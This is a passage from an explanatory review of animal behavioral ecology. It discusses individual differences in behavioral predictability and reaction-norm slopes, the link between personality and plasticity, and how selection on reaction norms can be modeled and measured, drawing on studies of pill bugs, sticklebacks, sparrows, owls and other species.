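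*The effect of heat waves on pill bug Armadillidium vulgare risk-taking strategies* (Sztruhala, Horváth and Herczeg, 2026) reports a similar test on 50 pill bugs. Half were kept at a steady 25°C, and half alternated daily between 25°C and 31°C. Six times at each temperature, the experimenters gently squeezed each animal, dropped it 10 centimeters and timed how long it stayed rolled up. In the heat, most groups stayed rolled up longer, and predictability was 27 percent lower in females and 7 percent lower in males, though only the difference in females was clear.

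Individual pill bugs differed in all three components, but not much in predictability. The estimates of ω were 0.12 and 0.11 in the two groups. These correspond to a CV_P of about the same size, which is less than half the average in the 2021 analysis. The three components weren't detectably correlated with one another, and an animal's predictability at 25°C didn't predict its predictability at 31°C. With six trials per temperature and such small differences, the study could easily have missed a real correlation.

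Predators may have a larger effect. In *Predation risk shapes among- and within-individual variation in behavior* (2026), McPherson, Martin and colleagues timed how long poison frog tadpoles from pools in French Guiana took to leave a shelter. Of these tadpoles, 48 came from pools with predatory dragonfly larvae and 169 from pools without them. The coefficient for predators in the second equation was 0.79, so the exposed tadpoles' times scattered about 2.2 times as much, with a range of 1.3 to 3.7. The two groups showed no clear difference in how predictably they moved around a new dish. The study didn't control which tadpoles lived with predators, so the larvae may have changed how the tadpoles behaved or eaten the more predictable ones.

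The differences between individual tadpoles are harder to trust. The published variances correspond to CV_P values of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, near or above the highest estimate in the 2021 analysis. But each tadpole had at most four trials per test, and the statistical model also fitted a trend across those trials, which leaves very little information about any one animal's scatter.

The clearest case of an effect on predictability alone comes from chickens. In *Behavioural predictability in chickens in response to anxiogenic stimuli*, Stingo-Hirmas, Rönnegård and colleagues (2025) gave hens either an implant of the stress hormone corticosterone or a placebo while they were laying. They tested 54 of the offspring in an open arena, eight times as chicks and eight times as adults. The hormone had no detectable effect on the average distance the offspring walked, but it reduced the residual variance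 in distance by about 37 percent, or the standard deviation by about a fifth. A comparison of averages alone would have missed this effect.

### Is it only noise?

Some residual variance certainly comes from what the researcher failed to measure properly or control, and a skeptic could argue that all of it does. O'Dea and colleagues suggest either estimating the measurement error and subtracting it, or measuring so precisely that the error hardly matters.

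Still, error that affects all the animals equally can't explain why they differ in predictability, and it makes those differences look smaller. Suppose two fish have true residual variances of 1 and 4, so that the second scatters twice as much as the first. If a poor stopwatch adds a variance of 5 to both, the totals are 6 and 9, and the second fish seems to scatter only 1.2 times as much. Error could create apparent differences only if it were larger for some animals than for others, as might happen if the observer had trouble following the fastest fish.

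Unrecorded conditions are a more serious problem. If noise from a nearby road disturbs every fish equally, it has the same effect as the stopwatch. But if it disturbs some fish more than others, the sensitive ones will look erratic even though they are responding consistently to the noise. Their apparent low predictability would then be a steep slope along an unmeasured gradient.

The 2021 analysis found that CV_P was a little over half as large in the field as in the laboratory (the range was 38 to 84 percent). The team attributes this to uncontrolled conditions adding similar amounts of scatter to every animal, as in the stopwatch example. The result is evidence against poor control as the main source of differences in predictability, because CV_P should then be higher in the field, where researchers control less. The guppies are further evidence against it, since they differed greatly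 in predictability under nearly constant conditions.

But the lower field values don't show that the scatter comes from within the animal. The field studies used different tests, such as how close a person could get before the animal fled, while the laboratory studies timed how long an animal took to emerge from a shelter. CV_P is also a relative measure. If laboratory animals had an average scatter of 1 minute with a standard deviation of 0.3 among individuals, and field animals had an average of 4 minutes with a standard deviation of 0.8, CV_P would be 0.3 in the laboratory and 0.2 in the field, even though scatter varied far more among the field animals in minutes. So unrecorded conditions could be creating sizable differences in scatter among field animals even though their CV_P is lower.

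Field values of CV_P aren't always low, either. Gulotta, Wightman and colleagues (2025), in *Harvest and natural predation shape selection for behavioural predictability*, tracked 108 male wild turkeys by GPS, with 9,403 daily records for each of four measures. CV_P was 0.28 for the birds' average speed and between 0.31 and 0.35 for their distances from open land, forest edges and the places where hunters park. Males that kept a more predictable distance from open land were less likely to survive, both among birds at risk from hunters and among those at risk from predators.

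This suggests that predictability matters to a turkey, but the study doesn't fully answer the skeptic's objection. Its equation for average behavior included the same change for every male when the hunting season began, so a male that reacted unusually strongly to the hunters would have a larger residual variance. Birds that stayed closer to open land were also more predictable, with a correlation of 0.59 between distance and unpredictability, so it is hard to tell whether their location or their predictability got them killed.

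Another test of the objection is whether predictability lasts. Mitchell, Fanson and colleagues cite earlier work in which individual differences in scatter persisted for months in laboratory mosquitofish and across seasons in wild lizards. In the chickens, a bird's predictability as a chick was unrelated to its predictability as an adult. However, its averages were also inconsistent between the two ages, and the adults had a much larger arena. Predictability seems to last in some cases, but it is unclear for how long.

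Evidence also suggests that individual predictability is partly heritable, meaning that genetic differences contribute to it. Mitchell, Beckmann and Biro cite studies that found this in marmots and guppies. Earlier, Stingo-Hirmas and colleagues found that variability in chickens had a genetic basis largely separate from that of average behavior. Random measurement error wouldn't run in families, but an inherited sensitivity to unrecorded conditions could, so heritability answers only half of the objection.

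The other half may not have a complete answer, because some of the unrecorded conditions are inside the animal. For instance, the activity of female mice rises and falls with a reproductive cycle of three to four days. A researcher who ignores the cycle will find mice with larger swings less predictable. If she records the cycle and adds it to the first equation, some of that scatter becomes a difference in slope, and the same mice appear more predictable even though their behavior hasn't changed.

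## Do individual animals differ in how strongly they respond?

Researchers have found individual differences in slope in crustaceans, fish, birds and mammals. These differences vary widely in size, and in some studies researchers can't distinguish them from noise. When researchers only record the conditions instead of setting them, differences in slope may partly reflect the different conditions that wild animals meet.

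### Experiments that change the conditions

Some of the largest differences between individuals come from a small study of fish foraging alone and in company. In *Interactions between boldness, foraging performance and behavioural plasticity across social contexts*, Ólafsdóttir and Magellan (2016) analyzed 11 trials for each of 22 threespine sticklebacks from an Icelandic lake. In six trials the fish was alone in its home tank, with food always in the same tube. It then did the same task in another tank, twice while a shoal of ten watched through a transparent divider and three times with one other fish beside it. In each trial an observer measured boldness as the time the fish took to leave its starting place by a rock, and also timed how long it then took to feed.

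The analysis used the logarithms of these times. These are the estimated slope variances:

| Environmental change | Behavior | Slope variance | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each further trial alone | Time to leave the rock | 0.03 | 0.00 to 0.10 |
| Each further trial alone | Time to feed | 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.20 |
| From alone to watched | Time to leave the rock | 2.32 | 0.58 to 4.40 |
| From alone to watched | Time to feed | 0.82 | 0.28 to 1.53 |
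| From alone to joined | Time to leave the rock | 2.31 | 0.68 to 4.36 |
| From alone to joined | Time to feed | 1.07 | 0.34 to 2.08 |

A variance of 2.31 corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.52 on the log scale, or a factor of 4.6 on the original scale. If having company cut one fish's time to a tenth of its time alone, it would cut the time of a fish one standard deviation more responsive to about a fiftieth.

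This study doesn't establish whether the fish differed in how they changed with practice, because the range for that variance reaches down to zero. The variances in the first two rows are small, but they are per trial. Between the first day and the seventh, x changes by six units, which multiplies the variance by 36 and turns 0.03 into about 1.1.

Every fish did the solitary trials first, then moved to a different tank for the social ones. Some of the difference between individuals' social slopes may therefore also reflect how they reacted to the move.

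The 50 pill bugs from the previous section, with six trials each at 25°C and 31°C, differed much less. Sztruhala and colleagues took the logarithm of the time each animal stayed rolled up and expressed it in standard deviations. On this scale, the standard deviation of the slopes was 0.18 in the group kept at a steady temperature (85 percent range 0.02 to 0.38) and 0.20 in the group whose temperature alternated (0.04 to 0.38). Squaring these gives slope variances of about 0.03 and 0.04. The team concludes that individuals differed in plasticity, but ranges above zero don't establish this, because a standard deviation can't be negative and its range would lie above zero even if all the animals responded alike. Both ranges also start very close to zero.

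When the average response is small, even a small spread of slopes can mean that some individuals respond in the opposite direction. Females from the steady group stayed rolled up for about 37 seconds at 25°C and 69 seconds at 31°C. That average increase is 2.5 times the standard deviation of the slopes, so nearly all of these females would be expected to stay rolled up longer in the heat. Females used to alternating temperatures went only from 27 seconds to 30. The spread of their slopes was about the same, so roughly a third of them would be expected to unroll slightly sooner in the heat, although someone who saw only the average might conclude that temperature had no effect on them.

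*Behavioral trait (co)variances and plasticity in response to turbidity in wild zebrafish* describes an experiment that varied how cloudy the water was. The experimenters kept 42 fish in clear water for a month and another 42 in cloudy water. They then tested every fish twice in each kind of water, which gave 336 scores for each of three behaviors: how soon a fish left a planted chamber, how much it moved around an open one, and how often it attacked a mirror. Cloudy water had little effect on the averages. Activity fell by 0.2 standard deviations, and the other two behaviors changed less.

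The study describes the individual differences in slope as substantial, but the design makes their size hard to judge. On each test day, every fish was tested first in the kind of water it had been living in, so its slope combines the effect of the water with the effect of being tested a second time. Also, 46 percent of the scores for leaving the chamber were at the five-minute limit. A fish that reached the limit in both kinds of water would seem not to respond to the difference, even if it would have stayed inside much longer in one than in the other without the limit.

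Temperature seems to have had a stronger effect on reef fish. Biro, Beckmann and Stamps (2010) studied juveniles of two coral reef species in *Small within-day increases in temperature affects boldness and alters personality*. The temperatures differed by less than 3°C, which the fish normally experience within a day. Average activity, boldness and aggressiveness rose by 2.5 to 6 times, according to Practical Fishkeeping's *Global warming affects fish personalities*. Some individuals changed little, while others became many times more active. Sztruhala and colleagues note that the fish's rank order also changed.

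Biro and colleagues observed natural temperature changes and also changed the temperature themselves. The sea warms during the day, so from observation alone they could have mistaken a response to light or hunger for a response to warmth.

### Parents in the wild

Two studies of house sparrows measured how often parents bring food to the nest. In *Individual variation in parental care reaction norms* (2011), the repeatability of visit rates was only 0.11, so a parent's identity did little to predict how often it visited. But parents differed in how much their visits increased as the nestlings grew, and in how they responded to their partner's visits. The researchers recorded these conditions but did not manipulate them. A partner's visits are especially hard to treat as an environmental variable because the partner may be responding to the parent being studied.

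A sparrow's slope might also reflect that year's nest more than the sparrow itself. *Biological links between personality and plasticity* (2023) compared parents across breeding attempts, using videos from the nestlings' first nine days. Individual slopes were modestly repeatable, so a parent that increased its feeding steeply with one brood tended to do so with another. Results from experiments that changed the number of nestlings for two hours didn't fully fit any of the three explanations tested for these consistent differences: that parents faced different combinations of conditions, that some parents were in better shape, or that some were better at noticing when nestlings needed more food.

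A similar problem arises with orangutan mothers. *Sumatran orangutan mothers differ in the extent and trajectory of their expression* tracked how maternal behavior changed as the young grew up. For three behaviors, including carrying, the slope of this change differed consistently between mothers, with standard deviations between 0.16 and 0.69. It also differed between offspring, with standard deviations between 0.17 and 0.72. So the way a mother changes with one infant depends on both her own lasting tendencies and that particular infant, to roughly similar degrees.

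Differences in one behavior don't imply differences in another, even within a species. House sparrows differed in how they adjusted their feeding visits, but the earlier study of their clutch sizes found no evidence that individuals within a population differed in slope.

### The idea that bold animals respond less

Many behavioral ecologists expect an animal's personality to predict its plasticity. The best-known version of this idea comes from research on how animals cope with stress. "Proactive" animals are bold, active and aggressive. They form routines and pay less attention to changes around them. "Reactive" animals are shyer and less aggressive, and adjust their behavior more. Ólafsdóttir and Magellan cite a study in which aggressive mice were equally aggressive in different social settings, while less aggressive mice changed their behavior.

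There are theoretical reasons to expect this. O'Dea and colleagues describe an argument that being proactive is mentally demanding, which leaves an animal less able to assess its surroundings. Niemelä, Vainikka and colleagues (2012), in *How does variation in the environment and individual cognition explain the existence*, start from the burden of maintaining the nervous tissue needed to gather and use information. They predict that responsive animals do best where conditions vary moderately, because in a constant environment the information isn't useful enough to justify that burden, and in a very changeable one animals can't keep up. If they are right, the mix of responsive and inflexible animals should differ from place to place.

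But theory can also predict the opposite. O'Dea and colleagues point out that animals with more resources may be able to meet the demands of both a proactive personality and plasticity, which would make proactive animals the more plastic ones.

The evidence is mixed too. In *Plasticity varies with boldness in a weakly-electric fish*, bolder fish changed less between a bright and a dark environment. The study measured plasticity by the variance within each individual, which may also include ordinary scatter from trial to trial. In the sparrows, by contrast, parents that visited often also increased their visits more as the nestlings grew. Feeding visits don't measure boldness, so this contradicts only the broader idea that animals with high scores respond less. The pill bug results are inconclusive. The correlation between intercept and slope was −0.07 in one group (range −0.69 to 0.59) and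 −0.57 in the other (range −0.93 to 0.05).

The sticklebacks seem to support the idea strongly, though the shy fish also had more room to speed up. The longer a fish took to leave the rock when alone, the more its time dropped when another fish joined it. The correlation between intercept and slope was −0.82, with a range of −0.93 to −0.45. In company the fish took only about 1.2 seconds on average, so a fish that took two seconds alone could speed up far less than one that took a minute.

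Ólafsdóttir and Magellan expected some negative correlation by chance, because a fish with unusually slow solitary trials will probably be faster later. To check whether the pattern was real, they correlated each fish's estimated boldness alone with its estimated boldness in company. The correlation was −0.73 when the fish were watched and −0.75 when they were joined, and the researchers took this as evidence that it was.

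However, they calculated boldness in company by adding twice the slope to the intercept. Adding the average slope once predicts about 0.8 seconds for the joined fish, close to the observed 1.2, while adding it twice predicts about a hundredth of a second. The doubling therefore looks like a mistake. With the slope added once, the published variances (2.33 for intercepts and 2.31 for slopes) and covariance (−1.83) give

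(2.33 − 1.83) / √(2.33 × (2.33 + 2.31 − 3.66)) ≈ 0.33

So fish that were shy alone probably stayed somewhat shyer than the others in company. They changed more because they were catching up.

### Lines that fan out or in

The sticklebacks' lines "fan in", meaning that the fish differ less when they are with others than when they are alone. O'Dea and colleagues mention two ways that lines could fan out instead. An animal's behavior might reinforce itself, as when a bold animal finds more food, which lets it be even bolder. Or perhaps only animals in good condition can respond well.

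When individuals' lines fan out, intercept and slope are positively correlated if the intercept is where the lines are closer together. But this correlation takes the sign of the slope into account, while the claim that bold animals respond less is about the size of the response, whether positive or negative.

Suppose three fish spend 3, 5 and 7 minutes in the open in clean water. A researcher then adds a predator smell, a food smell or a harmless dye:

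| | Shy fish | Middle fish | Bold fish | Correlation of intercept with signed slope | Correlation of intercept with size of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean water (intercept) | 3 | 5 | 7 | | |
| Change with food smell | +1 | +2 | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| Change with dye | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Change with predator smell | −3 | −2 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

In all three cases, the gap between neighboring fish widens from 2 minutes to 3, and the correlation between intercept and signed slope is 1. But the bold fish responds most to food, least to the predator smell, and as much as the shy fish to the dye, so only the predator smell fits the claim. If the researcher scored boldness by how long a fish stayed in the shelter, the intercepts and slopes would have the opposite signs.

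To correlate intercepts with the size of the response, O'Dea and colleagues take the absolute value of each individual's whole slope, |β + bᵢ|. The absolute value of bᵢ alone would measure how far a fish's slope is from the average, not how strongly the fish responds. The uncertainty in each slope matters especially here because an absolute value can't be negative, so noise can make an animal that doesn't respond seem to respond.

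*Evidence of personality-dependent plasticity in dairy calf movement behaviours* reports correlations between intercept and slope whose signs are easy to misread. When calves moved to social housing, they traveled further and spent less time in one place. The correlation was 0.57 for distance and −0.65 for time in one place. Despite the opposite signs, the calves with the highest scores on each measure changed most, because distance was rising and time in one place was falling. The result for distance suggests that more active calves are more plastic, but the other result suggests the reverse, since a calf that stays in one place for a long time is presumably inactive.

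The zebrafish study has the same problem. Among fish kept in clear water, the correlation between intercept and slope was −0.68 for both activity and aggression, and −0.87 for the time taken to leave the chamber. The study's interpretation is that fish with higher scores adjusted less. But the average response was close to zero, so a negative correlation mostly means that high scores fell in cloudy water and low scores rose, possibly by the same amount.

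A correlation of this size can also appear without any special link between personality and plasticity, because the study set zero at clear water, one end of the gradient. Suppose the fish differ equally in both kinds of water, with variance V, and the correlation between their scores in the two is r. A fish's slope is its cloudy-water score minus its clear-water score, which has a covariance of rV − V with the clear-water score and a variance of 2V(1 − r). The correlation between intercept and slope is therefore

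−√((1 − r)/2)

This is −0.5 for r = 0.5 and −0.68 for r = 0.08. The activity and aggression results are what one would expect if a fish's rank in clear water were almost unrelated to its rank in cloudy water.

*Biological links between personality and plasticity* found that a sparrow parent's average feeding rate was correlated with its slope at the middle nestling ages but not at hatching. The parents' lines are closest together where there is no correlation, so parents start out relatively alike and become more different as the nestlings grow. The study therefore attributes their individuality mainly to differences in plasticity.

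Wild dolphins' reaction norms converge as food becomes more plentiful. In a correction to *Dolphin social phenotypes vary in response to food availability*, Fisher and Cheney tracked the strength of each dolphin's social connections as salmon abundance varied naturally. Repeatability was about 0.12 when salmon were scarce and 0.02 at average abundance.

The scale of measurement can also make reaction norms fan out. If warming triples every fish's activity, a fish that crossed 2 grid lines a minute will cross 6, and one that crossed 10 will cross 30. Their reaction norms fan out in raw counts but are parallel on a logarithmic scale.

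### How far responsiveness carries over

The evidence so far is mostly against the idea that some animals are generally more responsive than others. If they were, an individual's slope for one behavior should help predict its slope for another. *Are some individuals generally more behaviorally plastic than others?* cites Biro and colleagues' finding that how much temperature changed a reef fish's activity was unrelated to how much it changed the fish's boldness. It also reports that zebrafish's responses to temperature didn't predict their responses to food deprivation, and that the nutmeg mannikins (a small finch) that were most plastic in one foraging game weren't the most plastic in another. In the cloudy-water experiment, individual slopes for the three behaviors were also uncorrelated, though with only four trials per fish, the study could have missed a moderate correlation.

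So calling an animal "plastic" without naming the behavior and the environmental change is risky. The link between personality and plasticity doesn't seem general either. Research on whether personality predicts learning shows a similar pattern. Dougherty and Guillette combined results across species and found a small but significant link when they ignored its direction. When they included the direction, the average was close to zero because the direction varied so much.

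Even the average response can differ in direction within a species. In the 2026 experiment, most groups of pill bugs became more cautious in the heat. But Joynson, Beckmann and Biro warmed the same species by 5°C for two days a week and found that the animals at first became much bolder (*Behavioural plasticity adjusts rapidly to repeated temperature increases*). This response shrank over the next two weeks, mainly because the animals also became bolder at the cooler temperature, so an individual's slope in the first week would have been a poor guide to its slope in the third.

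## Is the line itself a trait that can evolve?

Natural selection can change a trait over generations if individuals differ in it, the differences affect how many offspring they leave, and some of the differences are genetic. Individuals of some species do differ in slope, as the previous section described. But biologists have disagreed about whether selection can act on a slope itself, or whether slopes change only because selection acts on behavior in each environment.

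### Two descriptions of the same fish

In the character state description, introduced earlier as a way to estimate correlations between environments, a fish's time in the open in clean water is one trait and its time in the open with a predator smell is another. Both can evolve, and they usually evolve partly together because many of the same genes affect both. The researcher just draws the line by joining the two values. In the reaction norm description, the intercept and slope are the traits, and together they produce the behavior in each environment.

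Martin, Araya-Ajoy and colleagues (2025) review this dispute in *Estimating (Non)Linear Selection on Reaction Norms*. Classic theoretical models, such as Sara Via and Russell Lande's from 1985, used character states and treated changes in plasticity as a by-product of selection, and many biologists objected. In 1993 Via asked in a paper's title whether plasticity was a "target or by-product" of selection, and Samuel Scheiner replied that it is a trait selection can act on. In 1995 Via, Scheiner and four colleagues wrote a joint paper on where the field agreed and disagreed. Martin and colleagues consider the dispute largely resolved because theorists showed that the character-state and reaction-norm descriptions are mathematically equivalent.

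The equivalence is easy to see with two environments. Dekkers (2021), in *Multiple trait breeding programs with genotype-by-environment interactions based on reaction norms*, sets x to 0 in one environment and 1 in the other. If clean water is 0 and the predator smell is 1, the intercept is the fish's time in clean water, and the slope is its time with the smell minus its time in clean water. Fish C, with 7 minutes and 1 minute, has an intercept of 7 and a slope of −6. You can calculate both times from the intercept and slope, so the two descriptions contain the same information. Morrissey and Liefting (2016), in *Variation in reaction norms*, show that the difference between two environments gives the average slope between them even if the reaction norm is curved.

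Both descriptions also make the same predictions about evolution. Suppose each extra minute in the open with the predator smell lowers a fish's number of offspring by 0.2 times the population average, while time in the open in clean water has no effect. Biologists call such an effect on relative fitness a selection gradient. Suppose also that each behavior has a genetic variance of 1 and that their genetic covariance is 0.5. A trait's expected change over one generation is its genetic variance times its own gradient, plus its genetic covariance with the other trait times the other trait's gradient.

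| Description | Trait | Selection gradient | Genetic covariance between the two traits | Change in one generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character states | Time in clean water | 0 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| | Time with smell | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Line, zero at clean water | Intercept | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| | Slope | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Line, zero at predator smell | Intercept | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
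| | Slope | 0 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

All the genetic variances equal 1 in this example. In every version, the next generation spends 0.1 minutes less in the open in clean water and 0.2 minutes less with the smell, so the slope steepens by 0.1.

But for the same fish, the slope's selection gradient is −0.2 if zero is at clean water and 0 if zero is at the predator smell. In the second case, the slope changes only because it is genetically correlated with the intercept. For a straight line at least, part of the old dispute was therefore about where to put zero, since that choice determines whether the slope counts as a target of selection or a by-product.

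With three environments there are three character states, but a straight line has only two parameters, so the two descriptions match only if the reaction norms are straight or the researcher adds a term for curvature.

### What the equivalence leaves open

Although the two descriptions are equivalent, the line can be more useful than character states because it gives predictions for environments where nobody has taken measurements. Dekkers writes about livestock, whose breeders often keep their best animals on very healthy farms although most of the animals' descendants will live on farms with more disease. If breeders measure relatives on a healthy farm (x = 0) and on a heavily diseased one (x = 1), they can use the line to predict an animal's genetic value on a farm in between. If the line is straight, the predicted value at x = 0.4 is 0.6 times the animal's value on the healthy farm plus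 0.4 times its value on the diseased one. Character states alone give no prediction for an unmeasured farm.

Mitchell and Houslay worry that the reaction norm description encourages biologists to treat plasticity as a goal in itself. Individuals in one population often respond to the same stimulus in opposite directions. An animal that doesn't change may then be close to the average response, yet researchers who rank animals by the size of their response will describe it as "constrained". It may be doing what works best for it in both environments. Mitchell and Houslay would rather ask which behavior benefits an animal in each environment, though they accept that in some cases, such as learning, the amount or speed of change is the right thing to study.

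The equivalence also can't show how genes produce the behavior. A gene that makes a fish's nose more sensitive might affect only its response to predators, while a gene that makes it hungrier might keep it in the open whether or not predators are near. If most genetic variation were of these two kinds, level and responsiveness would have partly separate mechanisms. But the same genes might instead regulate behavior in every environment and have larger effects in some.

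Martin and colleagues cite experiments that found separate genetic control of a trait's level and its plasticity, for example in cold tolerance and body size. They also describe an experiment in which researchers selected parasitic wasps (*Nasonia vitripennis*) for learning to respond to colors. The wasps' descendants became better at learning associations in general, including with other kinds of stimuli and other rewards. Selection on a general learning mechanism would easily explain this result, which is hard to explain if each response is its own trait. Learning may be unusual in this respect, though. A general ability to learn doesn't imply a general tendency to respond to heat, predators and company, and there was little sign of one in the previous section.

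Genetic correlations are weaker evidence. *Multi-trait GWAS of reaction norm parameters reveals environment-responsive loci influencing reproductive performance* reports genetic correlations between intercept and slope of 0.71 for early pregnancy and 0.50 for rebreeding in Nellore heifers. The study interprets these values as evidence that performance and plasticity are partly under shared control. But correlations between intercept and slope depend on where the zero point of the environmental scale is set, and a value below 1 would also appear if some genes just had larger effects on good farms than on poor ones.

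### Breeding sticklebacks

The largest study of this kind on behavior is probably Dingemanse, Barber and colleagues' *Quantitative genetics of behavioural reaction norms* (2012). The team put each of more than 1,000 sticklebacks from several populations in an unfamiliar environment and measured how much it explored. They did so again over the next few hours, as the place became less new and presumably less frightening. The environmental variable was time since arrival, and the slope was the change in exploration over that time. Because the team knew how the fish were related, they could estimate how much genes contributed to the differences among them.

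Both the average level of exploration and its change over time (the slope) were heritable, so both could evolve. The genetic correlation between them was positive in some populations and negative in others. Selection on one trait also changes any trait that shares its genes. Selection for more exploratory fish would therefore increase slopes in a population with a positive correlation and decrease them in one with a negative correlation, even if the slope itself had no effect on survival.

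The opposite signs also mean that, around the zero point, the genetic differences among fish were growing with time in some populations and shrinking in others. This is hard to explain if bold animals are inflexible because of some basic fact about nervous systems, since that fact should hold in every population of a species. It suggests that the link between personality and plasticity can evolve, although either chance or selection could have produced the differences between populations.

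The phenotypic correlation, which researchers calculate from the fish's behavior without using the pedigree, predicted the genetic correlation poorly. Upbringing and condition also affect a fish's behavior, and they can push the correlation between intercept and slope in the opposite direction from the genes. Nearly all the intercept-slope correlations in the previous section were phenotypic, so they are weak evidence of how intercept and slope would evolve together.

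### Why different slopes might persist

If individuals with one particular slope had the most offspring in a population, selection should gradually remove the other slopes. Theorists have proposed several reasons why this might not happen.

Responding takes resources, such as the time an animal spends checking for predators or the nervous tissue it needs to process what it finds. If every animal needs the same resources to respond, that can't explain why individuals differ, because responding would be worthwhile either for all of them or for none. Some other difference must make responding more valuable to some animals than to others.

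Unreliable cues can turn physical differences between animals into differences in responsiveness. Dingemanse and Wolf review a model in which foraging animals receive an imperfect cue that a predator is nearby, and larger animals are less likely to be eaten. In an invented example, predators are present half the time and the cue is right 80 percent of the time, so the chance of a predator is 0.8 after the cue and 0.2 without it. Foraging gains an animal 1 unit of food but risks a loss that depends on the animal's size.

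| Animal | Loss from foraging when a predator is present | Expected loss after the cue | Expected loss without the cue | Best behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1.1 | 0.88 | 0.22 | Always forage |
| Medium | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | Forage only without the cue |
| Small | 8 | 6.4 | 1.6 | Never forage |

Only the medium animal responds to the cue. If the cue were perfect, all three would forage when there was no predator and hide when there was one. The large and small animals both have flat lines, but one is always bold and the other always shy, so this model doesn't support a simple rule that bold animals respond less.

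The model doesn't explain why animals differ in size. Differences in physical state may also account for few of the differences in personality. *Heterogeneous responsiveness to environmental stimuli* (Cavailles, Kuzmics and Grube, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which physical state explained only 3 to 8 percent of personality differences.

Cavailles and colleagues rely mainly on another idea, that responding benefits each animal less as more animals do it. In their simplest example, three birds feed at two places. The first always has 4 fish. The second has 2 fish in poor times and 8 in rich times, and a bird can find out which with a little effort. Birds at the same place share the fish equally.

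At equilibrium, one bird always goes to the first place, one always goes to the second, and the third checks and goes wherever there is more food per bird. Each bird gets 2 fish in poor times and 4 in rich times. If the first bird also started checking, all three would go to the second place in rich times and get only 2.7 fish each. If the third bird stopped checking and always went to the first place, it would get 2 fish in rich times instead of 4. So none of them gains by switching, and responsive and unresponsive birds coexist.

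In this example, a third of the birds in a large population would respond if checking took almost no effort. That share would rise to 60 percent if the food at the second place varied more widely, from a quarter to four times the amount at the first. If checking took enough effort, no birds would respond.

This explains why both types exist, but the birds could still take turns being responsive. For the differences to last, something has to keep each bird in its role. Cavailles and colleagues suggest small differences in physical state, perhaps too small to measure. That would fit the weak effects in the meta-analysis, but it also makes the idea hard to test. Dingemanse and Wolf describe a model in which responding gets easier with practice, so animals that responded in the past keep doing so.

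The game-theory paper *The Stability of Strategic Plasticity* is more pessimistic, concluding that dependence on what others do is probably not enough to maintain plasticity when plasticity reduces fitness by a realistic amount. This doesn't directly contradict the bird example, where the food supply also varies and checking takes little effort. But it means the explanation depends on how much responding reduces fitness, which is difficult to measure in a wild animal.

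Social life may also favor plasticity more generally. Martin, Westneat and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency dependence favours social plasticity and facilitates socio-eco-evolutionary feedback in fluctuating environments*, show mathematically that selection favors adjusting to others when an animal's best behavior depends on what they do and its social partners keep changing. This mainly explains why animals respond to each other at all, since selection for a steeper average slope doesn't by itself maintain differences between individuals.

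### Measuring selection on intercepts, slopes and scatter

To test such theories, researchers need to know whether animals with particular slopes leave more offspring. Many studies estimated each animal's slope first and then related it to fitness, ignoring the uncertainty in the slopes. *Selection on plasticity of seasonal life-history traits* (Brommer, Kontiainen and Pietiäinen, 2012) instead estimated both together, using 1,115 breeding records from 361 female Ural owls in Finland. Owls that lay later in the season lay fewer eggs, by about 0.06 eggs per day on average. Females differed in this slope, and the slope was related to how many fledglings they produced in their lifetimes. Clutch size is not behavior in the narrow sense, and owls partly control their laying date, but the method would also work for how boldness changes with predator smell.

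However, it could only detect selection toward steeper or shallower slopes, because it measured the covariance between slope and fitness. If fish with slopes of −1, −3 and −5 leave 2, 4 and 2 offspring, selection favors the middle slope, but the covariance is zero.

The method of Martin, Araya-Ajoy and colleagues can detect this kind of selection. It takes each fish's three deviations from the double hierarchical model (aᵢ for intercept, bᵢ for slope and cᵢ for scatter) and adds an equation for the fish's fitness, wᵢ:

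wᵢ = w₀ + s₁aᵢ + s₂bᵢ + s₃cᵢ + q₁aᵢ² + q₂bᵢ² + q₃cᵢ² + q₄aᵢbᵢ + q₅aᵢcᵢ + q₆bᵢcᵢ + residual

The s terms measure directional selection. If s₂ is positive, fish with higher slopes leave more offspring. The squared terms measure whether selection favors the middle or the extremes. If q₂ is negative, fitness curves downward as slopes move away from the best value, as in the example of the three fish. If q₂ is positive, selection can favor both unusually high and unusually low slopes. The last three terms measure selection on combinations of traits. A positive q₄ means that a high slope is more beneficial, or less harmful, in a fish with a high intercept.

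The computer estimates all the equations at once, so a fish with few trials has an uncertain slope in the fitness equation too. This avoids a common bias that arises when a researcher relates fitness to a single trial per fish. If only the lasting part of the behavior affects fitness, a repeatability of 0.4 then shrinks the estimated effect to 40 percent of its true size.

Martin and colleagues tested the method on 500 simulated data sets of 100 to 1,000 animals, with three to seven behavioral measurements per animal and selection of varying strength. The estimates were unbiased on average. Adding animals improved them more than adding behavioral measurements per animal, and measuring fitness more than once hardly helped. Selection for middle or extreme values was harder to detect than directional selection. They recommend about 500 animals or more as a rule of thumb.

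The simulations used normally distributed behavior and fitness, so they show that the method works under favorable conditions. Real reaction norms may curve, and numbers of offspring are rarely normally distributed. The method allows for both, but the simulations didn't test them. The recommended sample is also far larger than those in most of the studies described so far, such as the studies of 104 guppies and 108 turkeys, and selection in nature tends to be weak.

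An early application to house sparrows found that selection on scatter in clutch size ran in opposite directions for two parts of fitness. Females whose clutch sizes varied more were better at producing high-quality offspring, while those with steadier clutch sizes produced more offspring. Martin and colleagues suggest that the variable females were adjusting to unrecorded changes in their surroundings. If so, part of the apparent selection on scatter was selection on unmeasured slopes.

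They also warn against assuming that an intercept or slope affects fitness just because the equation has a term for it. A fish's fitness in a particular environment may depend instead on how far its behavior is from the best behavior there. As the table of selection gradients showed, moving the zero point can make direct selection on the slope appear or disappear.

### What researchers mean by personality

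Whether "personality" can evolve also depends on what the word means. The statistical definition requires only that individuals differ in average behavior, so fish A and B have personalities even though both respond to predators. Many verbal definitions also require limited plasticity. Under those definitions, A and B would have less personality if their parallel lines became steeper, even if the gap between them stayed the same.

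Sánchez-Tójar, Moiron and Niemelä (2022), in *Terminology use in animal personality research*, surveyed 430 researchers and found both meanings in common use. About 47 percent interpreted personality as differences in average behavior, and 39 percent as those differences combined with limited plasticity. An earlier version of the paper, *Ambiguous terminology in animal personality research*, attributes the split partly to the field's founding articles. Some of these defined personality only by differences among individuals, while others also required little variation within each individual.

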